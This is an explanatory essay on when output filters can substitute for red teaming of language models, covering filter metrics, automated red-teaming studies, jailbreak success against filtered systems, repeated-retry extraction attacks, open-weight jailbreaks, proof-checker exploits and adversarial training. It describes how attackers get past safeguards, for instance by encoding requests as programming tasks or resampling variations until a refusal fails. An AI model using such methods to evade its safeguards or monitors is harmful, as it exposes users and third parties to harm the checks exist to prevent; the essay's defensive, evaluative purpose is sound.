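# When output filters can replace adversarial search for model failures, and when they cannot

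## What are output filters and red teaming, and why might one replace the other?

An output filter is a detector that checks what an AI model produces and blocks or reroutes whatever it scores as harmful. Red teaming is the deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model fail. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both. But an automated search needs a tool to recognise the failures it finds, and the same tool can be used to block them. In 2023 a group of researchers therefore concluded that searching for more failures adds little where such a tool already exists.

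### Where a filter sits and what it returns

A filter can inspect the user's request, the model's reply, or both together. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the common arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))). One filter checks the prompt P, the language model answers, and a second filter checks the answer before the user sees it. An input filter can stop a request before the model runs, but it can't take the reply into account. An output filter sees only the reply, so it may miss harmful content written in agreed code words. Some developers therefore run a detector over the reply and the conversation together, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls an exchange classifier.

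A filter can be a few lines of code that look for a pattern, such as the digits of a phone number. More often it is a classifier, a model trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide documents a free classifier for developers. For each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm instructions and graphic violence, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes or no. It also returns one overall flag. In the guide's example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the classifier flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. OpenAI advises developers to treat these scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions, and warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. The classifier becomes a filter once a developer adds a rule that acts on its results.

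Many classifiers are themselves language models. The developer shows the model a reply and asks whether it is harmful, yes or no. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the score can be calculated from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (2026) gives the formula p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)) for a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark. If "Yes" has probability 0.06 and "No" has 0.02, the score is 0.75.

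The filter blocks any reply that scores above a set threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would block that reply, while 0.8 would let it through. Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful replies through but blocks more harmless ones. Developers often choose a threshold by first deciding how many harmless replies they are willing to block. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations.

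Four kinds of result are possible, and most of the vocabulary of filtering consists of ratios between them. Xin and colleagues tested six filters on 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, so that a request for bomb-making instructions had a partner about the history of bomb technology. For LlamaGuard, an open classifier from Meta, their published rates correspond to roughly these counts:

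| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 400 | 25 | 425 |
| Let through | 17 | 392 | 409 |
| Total | 417 | 417 | 834 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the filter lets through, here 17 of 417, or 4%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks, here 25 of 417, or 6%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 400 of 425, or 94%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful. It is 50% in this test because the researchers built the set that way. The 94% precision depends on this base rate, which no real traffic has.

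A filter's miss rate means little without its false alarm rate. PromptGuard, another of the six, missed none of the harmful requests but also flagged all the harmless ones, so its precision was 50%, the same as blocking everything.

### How the search became automatic

The "red" in red teaming comes from a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified systems, and the practice spread quickly among AI developers after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For language models, red teaming usually means that people talk to the model and try to get it to give false or harmful replies.

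Human testers are slow and expensive, and they tend to try inputs that people would think of. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to do the testing instead. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. The "red" model wrote a question, the chatbot replied, and a classifier scored the reply for offensiveness. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a failure.

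In the simplest version, the red model received only the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and the number 1, and continued the list. The researchers sampled from it until they had half a million distinct questions. The classifier marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies, or 18,444, as offensive. Hardly any of these replies required provocation, since the same classifier marked only 2.3% of the questions as offensive.

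The team then showed the red model examples of questions that had already worked, which raised the rate of offensive replies to 7.7%. Training the model on those questions raised it to 8.7%. The team also used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise a reward. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, so it climbs steeply as r approaches 1. This kind of training tends to collapse onto a single winning question, so the team added a penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. With the strongest penalty they tried, the rate was 13.9%, close to the 11.7% for questions written by paid human adversaries. With the weakest, it passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

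The 40% therefore measures how well the search exploits one weak spot, not how often a user would get an offensive reply. Even the 3.7% is only a rough guide to that frequency, because real users do not draw their questions from that list.

The search did help identify possible fixes. One joke about dyslexic people, which the chatbot often repeated, occurred 546 times in Gopher's training text, where developers could delete it before the next training run. Perez and colleagues also proposed remedies that were effectively output filters, such as a blocklist of phrases that often appeared in offensive replies. When they searched for leaked contact details, a pattern match found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies, and they recommended blocking any number that was rare in the training text.

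### The substitution argument

If a pattern match can find every phone number in a test, it can also do so in deployment, so a cleverer search for phone numbers would probably add little. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that red teaming has "limited marginal value" when developers can easily classify failures in advance, because they could filter the bad text out of the training data or the model's outputs.

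When the search and the filter use the same classifier and threshold, the filter blocks everything the search can find, almost by definition. The classifier gives reply y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and the search succeeds when it finds a pair with r(x, y) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. The filter withholds every reply that meets this same condition. If DeepMind had put its offensiveness classifier between the chatbot and the public, none of those 18,444 replies would have reached users. Harmful replies that score below t would still get through, but the search would miss them too, because the classifier labels them harmless.

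This means that the argument does not need a perfect classifier. It needs the search and the filter to share one.

It also assumes that filtering is practical, which on the whole it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence, rates filtering inputs and outputs as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse. It lists the extra computing and a vulnerability to some attacks as drawbacks.

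Casper and colleagues also criticized earlier red-teaming papers for rarely addressing the difficulty of classifying harmful output and rarely accounting for simple filtering as a baseline. The missing baseline matters because a filter can sometimes block every failure that a search finds. A paper may report that its new search draws toxic text from a model 40% of the time, according to some toxicity classifier. A filter running that classifier at the same threshold would block all of that text.

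They wanted to change red teaming rather than abandon it. They proposed starting without a classifier, sampling a wide range of the model's outputs, having people label them, training a classifier on the labels, and only then searching for prompts. Among other things, they tried this on false statements, where an off-the-shelf classifier had misdirected the search. The objection still has some force against their last step, because the new classifier can also run as a filter, which they list among its uses. But no filter could have replaced the earlier work, in which people looked at what the model did and decided what should count as a failure.

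### The classifier is often wrong

The obvious reply is that the detector makes mistakes, a point Perez and colleagues had made a year earlier in their discussion of limitations. They wrote that a classifier with many false alarms is useful only for suggesting possible failures for people or other classifiers to check. A classifier that misses many failures is worse, because whole kinds of failure go unnoticed. They suggested lowering the threshold to reduce the misses, though this causes more false alarms.

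Their own classifier was right 84.5% of the time on its test data, but it had learned to treat a remark's position in the dialogue as evidence of whether it was offensive. In the training dialogues, a human adversary always spoke first, and the odd-numbered turns were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive as the others. When the researchers put "Hello" before each red-team question, which moved the question to the second turn, the share of questions labeled offensive fell by a factor of 3.5. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this fault, because the test dialogues had the same structure.

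Newer classifiers still miss harmful outputs, at widely varying rates. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight evaluators from the red-teaming literature on identical outputs from two Llama models under attack. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the responses by hand and found 48 harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the 48 (6%) and flagged 20 responses that the human had passed. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 (44%) and wrongly flagged 6. OpenAI's moderation model missed 35 (73%) and wrongly flagged 45.

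Only one person labeled the responses, so some of the disagreement may come from the labels. But much of it is easy to explain. OpenAI's model has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for things like fake news. Many of its false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The attack's measured success rate also depended on the threshold. When another evaluator scored the responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

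A stronger judge does not remove the problem either. *X-AgentRed*, a 2026 study of automated red teaming for AI agents, had two recent models judge the same scenarios. For the target GPT-5.6 Sol, the harm rate was 46.0% with Anthropic's Opus 5 as judge and 23.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both judges found harm in only 19.6% of scenarios. For the target Claude Opus 4.8, the order reversed, with a harm rate of 16.4% from Opus 5 and 19.6% from GPT-5.6, so Opus 5 was not simply the stricter judge.

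Errors on this scale mean that a filter still lets real harm through. They are a weaker argument for red teaming than one might expect, because a search that relies on the same classifier has the same blind spots. The search can catch failures the filter misses if it uses a different judge, such as a human reader or a model too slow and expensive to run on all traffic. It can also use a lower threshold, because a false alarm in a search takes a reviewer a minute, while a false alarm in a filter denies a user an answer. If the filter blocks only replies that score 0.5 or higher, the search can also review those that score 0.3 and find harmful ones that the filter would let through.

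### Searching the model or searching the system

The argument so far concerns searching the model without filters. A search can also target the whole system with its filters running, as a user would encounter it. Majumdar and colleagues criticise current practice for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting the larger systems around them. Xin and colleagues found that earlier evaluations of jailbreaks, the prompting tricks that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, had also tested the model alone.

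They count an attack on the system as successful if the input filter passes the prompt, the output filter passes the reply, and a separate judge finds the reply harmful. The judge has to differ from the output filter, or no attack could succeed.

An attack that succeeds more often than another against a model without filters can be worse at getting past the filters. Xin and colleagues tested one attack that succeeded on 97% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo alone. With either OpenAI's moderation model or LlamaGuard checking inputs and outputs, none of its attempts passed both checks. A second attack, CodeChameleon, disguises a request as a programming task and encrypts the harmful part. It succeeded only 54% of the time against the model alone, but OpenAI's filter caught just 1% of its prompts and 53% of the replies, so 47% of attempts passed both checks. With LlamaGuard, 21% did.

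The researchers report that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique they tried, and conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated the practical threat. This is good evidence for the substitution argument as applied to the bare model, with some reservations. "At least one filter" is a generous standard, because a developer may run only one and because one of the six, PromptGuard, flags everything. Most of the attacks also came from research that ignored filters, so their designers had not tried to get past one.

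The argument that an output filter can replace red teaming does not apply when the red team attacks the whole system, including the filter. By definition, a successful attack produces a harmful output that the filter failed to stop, and running the same filter again would not stop it.

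## When does a filter make further search unnecessary?

If a search uses the same classifier and threshold as the filter, it can report only replies that the filter would block. A small example shows how much such a search can miss.

Suppose a red team collects 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. The team's classifier flags 80 of the harmful replies and 200 harmless ones, so the team reports 280 failures. If the same classifier ran as an output filter, it would block all 280. The other 20 harmful replies would reach users, and nobody on the team knows about them. If the team collects ten times as many replies and the rates stay the same, it reports 2,800 failures, all of which the filter would block, and misses 200 harmful replies that the filter would let through.

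The filter's threshold must be no higher than the search's, and both must score the same text. If the search scores a reply alone and the filter scores it together with the conversation, the scores can differ, and the filter may let through some of the replies the search finds. The same can happen if the classifier gives the same text different scores on different runs.

A more powerful search does not make up for an inaccurate classifier, because it only gets better at finding whatever raises the classifier's score. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims, and used it to reward a search for prompts that draw false statements from GPT-3. The classifier marked 95% of the replies to these prompts as false, compared with 61% of ordinary replies. But the replies had no apparent tendency to be untrue. They tended to be toxic or violent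 passages that made no factual claim, so the search had mostly found false positives. The classifier would also have made a bad filter, since human labellers judged only 22% of the ordinary statements to be plainly false.

A search that uses the same classifier as the filter can still be useful. It finds prompts for which the filter would block the model's reply, and developers can train the model to answer those prompts acceptably. Users would then get fewer blocked replies. The training might also reduce the harmful replies that the classifier misses, but it could leave them just as common because it targets only the replies the classifier flags.

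### How much harm gets through

The expected harm that remains once a filter is in place, its residual risk, is a product of four numbers:

R = V × h × m × c

The harmful replies that a filter misses in some period cost R = Vhmc, where V is the number of replies, h is the share of them that are harmful, m is the filter's miss rate and c is the average cost of a harmful reply that reaches someone. If a service gives 10 million replies a month and one in 10,000 is harmful, a filter with a 5% miss rate lets 50 harmful replies through. If each does $20 of damage, R is $1,000 a month.

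R is also the most that further searching could save by preventing harm. Even repairing every remaining failure would save this service only $1,000 a month, so a $50,000-a-month red team would not pay for itself by preventing harm.

The miss rate here is an average over the harmful replies that users actually draw from the model, so it doesn't limit an adaptive attacker, who changes their inputs in response to what the filter blocks. For a prompt x, let q(x) be the chance that the model gives a harmful reply and the filter lets it through. In ordinary traffic, h × m is the average of q(x) over all the prompts people send. The attacker looks for a prompt where q(x) is high and can then send it repeatedly. After M independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^M. A 95% chance of success takes about 300 tries if q is 1% and about 3,000 if q is 0.1%. *Estimating near-verbatim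 extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many samples it takes to see a model reproduce a memorised passage.

Attackers can make hundreds or thousands of attempts to get past a safeguard. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial models. When a model refused, they sent random variations of the request until one worked. For the first Harry Potter novel, this took 258 variations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. Claude then reproduced 95.8% of the book almost word for word, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter. Most of their experiments recovered a tenth of a book or less, and the safeguards they faced included the models' own refusals as well as any filters.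 Still, one success in 258 tries is an average failure rate of only 0.4% for Claude's safeguards, which would look excellent even though that one failure led to the extraction of nearly the whole book.

### Six conditions

The substitution argument and the formula together suggest when a developer can reasonably stop searching:

1. The developer can define the harm in advance. Otherwise there is nothing to train a classifier on.
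2. The harm is visible in the text that the filter receives. For any kind of harm that leaves no trace there, the miss rate is 100%.
3. Every use of the model passes through the filter.
4. The miss rate holds for the inputs that users will choose, which may differ from the ones in the test.
5. Blocking is cheap, so that false alarms do little damage.
6. No single miss is catastrophic.

Unfiltered use matters more as the filter improves. If a share u of traffic avoids a filter with miss rate m, the effective miss rate is u + (1 − u)m. When 1% of traffic avoids the filter, a 5% miss rate rises to just under 6%, while a 0.1% miss rate rises to 1.1%, an elevenfold increase.

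False alarms can cost more than misses. If the service above wrongly blocks 0.1% of its harmless replies, about 10,000 users a month lose an answer. At 50 cents each, that is $5,000, five times the residual risk. Searching for harmless prompts that set off the filter might then be worth more than another search for harmful replies.

The condition about catastrophe is needed because a thousand insults and one disaster have the same expected harm if their totals match. Suppose one reply in a billion is both catastrophic and missed by the filter. A service that gives a billion replies a year has a 63% chance of at least one such reply in that time. A developer can learn from the first few missed insults and adjust the filter, but adjusting it after a disaster is too late to prevent the harm.

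### Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A proof checker comes close to meeting all six conditions. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and its kernel is the small program that accepts or rejects each step. A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid proof, which means its miss rate is zero even on inputs written to fool it. A sound checker is therefore equally reliable whether the proof comes from an honest mathematician or from an AI system that has learned to exploit weak checks.

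On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in search of a mistake. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and several separate checkers accept the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged many of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that an independently written checker called nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes.

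The checkers also raised false alarms, but these caused little trouble. Five modules exceeded one checker's default step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it. Older versions of two other checkers declined the proof because they did not support a type of definition it uses, and a newer version of one of them accepted it.

Once the proof itself is settled, an error could lie only in the statement or in the checkers. The statement amounts to a line of code requiring every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, to have real part 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Lean's mathematics library, so Alpöge's proof had to establish a statement that other people had written.

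Other statements are harder to trust, and a proof checker can't catch a mistake in them because it only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

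Checkers also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof exploited a fault in Lean's kernel that allowed a malicious program to get any theorem accepted, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). The developers pushed a fix an hour after the formal report, according to the account excerpted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Six days before that fix, Lean had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

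In September the security firm Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, this time through a fault outside the kernel, in a function that splits text strings. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that the fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. A successful compile would therefore have been weak evidence by itself. The certification is much stronger because several independent checkers examined an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the source files could not affect. Two of the checkers have been formally proved sound, relative to set theory.

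People still have to search for errors, but they search the proof checker instead of each new proof. That leaves far less to search, and fixing the checker improves every later check.

### Phone numbers and memorised text

For ordinary language, the closest thing to a sound checker is a filter that looks for exact patterns. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested one that removes personal details from prompts before a model receives them, though the same patterns could run on the model's replies. On 100 synthetic résumés, the filter caught 800 of 900 details (88.9%). It caught every email address, phone number, street address and date of birth, along with the name of each résumé's owner, which the system already had. It missed all 100 referees' names because a name the system has never seen matches no pattern.

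The filter's overall miss rate was 11%, but it missed no phone numbers and every unfamiliar name, so a red team should concentrate on names rather than phone numbers. Adding software that recognises names raised the overall detection rate to 100%. However, the résumés all used one layout and the 100 referees shared only five names, so this result may not hold for more varied résumés.

Microsoft's Presidio, one of the tools that scored 100% on those résumés, often missed disguised internet addresses in *CTIGuardian* (2025), a study of privacy leaks from models trained on cybersecurity reports. Security analysts routinely put brackets around the dots in an address to prevent accidental clicks, so these are normal inputs in that field, not attacks. Adding patterns for the common disguises helped, but *CTIGuardian* calls the approach "inherently reactive". Someone has to notice a new disguise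 before anyone can write a pattern for it.

Memorised text raises a different problem, because a filter can catch everything it is defined to catch and still release what it was meant to stop. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that checks each token (a word or word fragment) as the model produces it. If the next token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list drawn from the training data, the filter makes the model choose another. The list is stored in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes reports false matches but never overlooks a real one, so the miss rate for listed sequences is exactly zero.

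The models produced near-copies instead. They misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", but most readers would still call the text copied. When the researchers counted close matches as well as exact ones, they found up to twice as much memorised text, though they warn that their similarity score both overcounts and undercounts.

They found the same weakness in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, which offers an option to block suggestions that match public code. Giving the variables French names was enough to get a famous function from the video game *Quake* past the filter. Some near-copies got through without any such trick, because Copilot had changed the capitalisation or spacing. Blocking exact matches does at least leave most suggestions untouched. GitHub compares stretches of about 150 characters with public code and typically finds a match in under 1% of suggestions.

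A filter for exact copies can miss many near-copies. In newer measurements, Cooper and colleagues extracted 1.42% of the tested Wikipedia passages word for word from the open model OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences. In some of their experiments, a passage with no measurable chance of appearing exactly had a more than 85% chance of appearing in nearly the same words.

A developer can't list every near-copy of a passage. For a passage of 50 tokens (words or word fragments) and a vocabulary of 32,000, more than a trillion versions differ from the original in at most two places. The filter has to measure similarity instead and block outputs above some threshold, which brings back misses and false alarms. Exact matching therefore makes further search unnecessary only for exact copies. Someone still has to search for other outputs that people would count as copying.

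### Ordinary users and moderate harms

Many services, such as a chatbot that is occasionally rude, have no exact test for what they want to block, but a single miss would do little harm. Casper and colleagues sampled 80,000 sentences from GPT-2-xl, a small early language model. An existing classifier, used in place of human judges, labelled under 1% of them toxic. The classifier they trained correctly identified 76% of the toxic sentences in a validation set and over 99% of the non-toxic ones. If a service gave a million replies a month and 1% were toxic, a filter with that miss rate would let through 2,400 toxic replies.

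Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each miss does. If users can report a rude reply or ignore it, the developer might accept the 2,400 misses or lower the threshold to reduce them. The developer could also have people read a random sample of the released replies to find some of the misses and check whether the miss rate is still 24%.

Casper and colleagues' search for bad prompts raised the share of toxic replies from under 1% to 31%. If the filter still missed 24% of toxic replies, 74,400 toxic replies in the million would get through. But their search rewarded replies that the classifier flagged, so a filter using that classifier would probably block more than 76% of the toxic ones. Someone trying to beat the filter would instead look for toxic replies that the classifier scored low, and the miss rate for those could be close to 100%.

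For moderate harms, it may not matter much that a persistent user can get past the filter. Someone who spends an evening getting a chatbot to insult them is not harmed much. It matters more if they want a thousand insults to send to somebody else, because each insult then harms a person who never used the chatbot.

### Models that anyone can download

An output filter usually runs on the developer's servers as a separate program. If the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run the model on their own machines without the filter, including the people the filter was meant to stop. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the model itself, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

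That training can be weak. In May 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request, but three jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The most successful took about 15 minutes of effort. Someone had already posted it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

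The researchers used DeepSeek's own online service, so they did not measure the effect of removing a filter, but their results show that the built-in refusals would give little protection without one. They also show that testing with direct requests can be badly misleading, since the same model went from refusing everything to refusing almost nothing when the inputs changed. Someone with the weights does not even need a jailbreak. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found in *Illusory Safety* that the guardrails of DeepSeek's earlier R1 model, like those of other open-weight models, were easy to remove.

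Other companies can also serve the model to the public. For example, Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* advertises a later version on Fireworks' platform. These companies can add their own filters, but DeepSeek's filter, if it has one, does not come with the weights.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still act on what a red team finds. FAR.AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release and bypassed all of its real-time safeguards, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. OpenAI was able to address the vulnerability before the public had access. DeepSeek can improve its next model, but it cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on one of them will keep working.

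## How low a miss rate can testing establish?

A developer who wants to rely on a filter needs to estimate its miss rate, m. The only way to do this is to run the filter on examples that people have already judged harmful. The filter's overall accuracy is no substitute, because nearly all replies are harmless and accuracy mostly reflects how the filter treats those. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that blocks nothing is 99.99% accurate but misses every harmful reply. At that base rate, doubling the miss rate from 5% to 10% lowers accuracy by 0.0005 percentage points.

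### The rule of three

A filter that catches every harmful example in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. For example, a filter that misses one harmful reply in 1,000 has a 90% chance of catching all 100 examples in a test. If the n examples are independent, a filter with miss rate m catches them all with probability (1 − m)^n. This probability is 5% when m is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n harmful examples and no misses, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

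If a filter catches every harmful example in a test of 300, the result supports a miss rate below 1%. Catching all 3,000 in a larger test supports a rate below 0.1%. To show that a filter misses fewer than one in 100,000, a test needs about 300,000 harmful examples, and the filter must catch them all. If it misses one, the test needs about 474,000 examples to support the same claim.

Few developers could collect 300,000 harmful replies from ordinary traffic. The service in the earlier example gives 10 million replies a month, of which 1,000 are harmful, so it would need 25 years to produce that many. People would also have to find them among 3 billion replies. They couldn't save time by reading only what the filter flags, because the misses are all among the replies it lets through.

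Developers can write or generate harmful examples instead, but the measured miss rate then applies to those examples, which may be easier or harder to catch than the harmful replies users get from the model. Generated examples are also rarely independent. If a program makes 300,000 examples by rewording 3,000 requests, and the filter treats every rewording of a request alike, the test is only as informative as one with 3,000 examples.

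### Errors in the labels

Mistakes by the people who label the examples limit what a test can show, however large it is. If they label a harmless reply as harmful and the filter correctly lets it through, the test records a miss. Let e be the share of the "harmful" examples that are really harmless, and f the filter's false alarm rate on them. Then:

measured miss rate = (1 − e)m + e(1 − f)

If e is 0.1% and f is 5%, a perfect filter appears to miss 0.095% of harmful replies, which is 285 false misses in a test of 300,000 examples. The developer can fix this by having someone recheck all 285.

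The opposite mistake is much harder to fix. When a labeller and the filter both miss the harm in a reply, the test counts the reply as harmless and correctly passed. Finding these cases would require rereading every reply that both passed, which in ordinary traffic is nearly all replies.

### Redwood Research's story filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to build a filter that would almost never miss. The researchers used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophes. A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A classifier scored the new sentence, and the filter rejected it if it seemed to introduce an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. The model could then try again, up to 100 times.

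The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 story snippets that contractors had labelled. They followed this with three rounds of adversarial training, in which people or programs search for examples that the classifier gets wrong and the developer adds them to the training data:

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples.
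2. GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier passed. This added 12,514 examples, though labellers found injuries in only 21% of them.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

The team chose the lowest threshold that did not noticeably make the stories worse, as judged by contractors who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences. For the final classifier, the threshold was a score of 0.18%, and the filter rejected 24.5% of harmless sentences. These rejections did little damage because the model could write another sentence, whereas a chatbot that refused a quarter of its users' harmless questions would be close to useless.

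The researchers then collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The final filter missed two of these. Its overall accuracy was only about 76%, while a filter that passed every snippet would have scored 97.6%.

Two misses in 2,447 is a miss rate of 0.08%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01% to 0.30%, a thirtyfold range. If the true rate were 0.01%, a test of this size would produce two or more misses only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.30%, two or fewer misses would be about as unlikely. The test also could not show whether adversarial training had helped on ordinary stories, since the classifier missed two injuries before the three rounds of training and three after the first round. As Ziegler and colleagues point out, random sampling is a very expensive way to measure a filter this reliable.

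Possible labelling errors add to the uncertainty. Two people labelled each test snippet, and they disagreed on 391, nearly 200 times the number of misses. A third person settled these disagreements, but nobody rechecked the snippets on which the first two agreed. If ten of the 97,586 snippets labelled harmless contained an injury that the filter also missed, the true miss rate would be 0.49%, above the top of the interval.

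The miss rate also differs from the rate at which the finished system fails. When a violent scene leads the filter to reject nine sentences out of ten, the model keeps writing until one is accepted, which gives the filter more chances to miss an injury. After giving such scenes extra weight, the researchers estimated that about one accepted sentence in 45,000 contained an injury. They warned that the uncertainty was probably larger than their calculated interval because they had seen so few misses.

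Adversarial training made the filter harder to attack. Contractors using the rewriting tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a miss in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The test on ordinary stories could not detect this improvement or measure how easily people could still find misses. The final classifier missed only about one injury in 1,200 on ordinary stories, yet at 26 minutes per miss, one contractor using the tool would find about 18 misses in an eight-hour day.

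Many of those misses were mild. A researcher rated ten of the final classifier's misses, and in the worst, a character who has died sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he is dead too. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found misses with direct injuries. They and the contractors could see the score change as they edited, which most attackers cannot. The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. The researchers expected larger classifiers to do much better but still miss things a person would notice.

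### A thousand tries

The earlier formula for repeated attempts also works with a filter's miss rate. If the model gives a harmful reply every time and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in k tries is 1 − (1 − m)^k:

| Miss rate | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
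| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Over a thousand independent tries, Redwood's interval of 0.01% to 0.30% corresponds to a 10% to 95% chance of at least one miss.

Real tries are not independent, because some prompts are much more likely than others to get a harmful reply past the filter. Suppose the average miss rate is 0.1%. If the misses are spread evenly over all prompts, someone who sends the same prompt a thousand times has a 63% chance of success. If the filter always misses the replies to one prompt in a thousand and never misses others, repeating a single prompt almost never helps. But an attacker who tries a thousand different random prompts still has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and that prompt will then work every time.

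Attackers also learn from each block, so their later attempts may be better than their earlier ones. Developers can allow for this by testing repeated attacks directly instead of calculating from m. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which automated attackers adjust their strategy over several turns. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran this test on the model without its filters, but a developer could score a filter the same way.

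Developers can try to keep k small. For example, OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that its monitors flag for dangerous biology or cybersecurity requests. *chatgpt agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post on an earlier OpenAI system, doubts that bans will work, because users can probably use several accounts.

OpenAI argues in the system card for its GPT-5.6 preview that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the number of turns if each needs its own jailbreak. Whether this is right depends heavily on what happens after a block. If one block ends the whole attempt, the argument holds, because ten misses in a row at a miss rate of 0.1% are practically impossible. If the attacker can retry each step until it works, ten misses take about 10,000 tries on average, only ten times as many as one miss.

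### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

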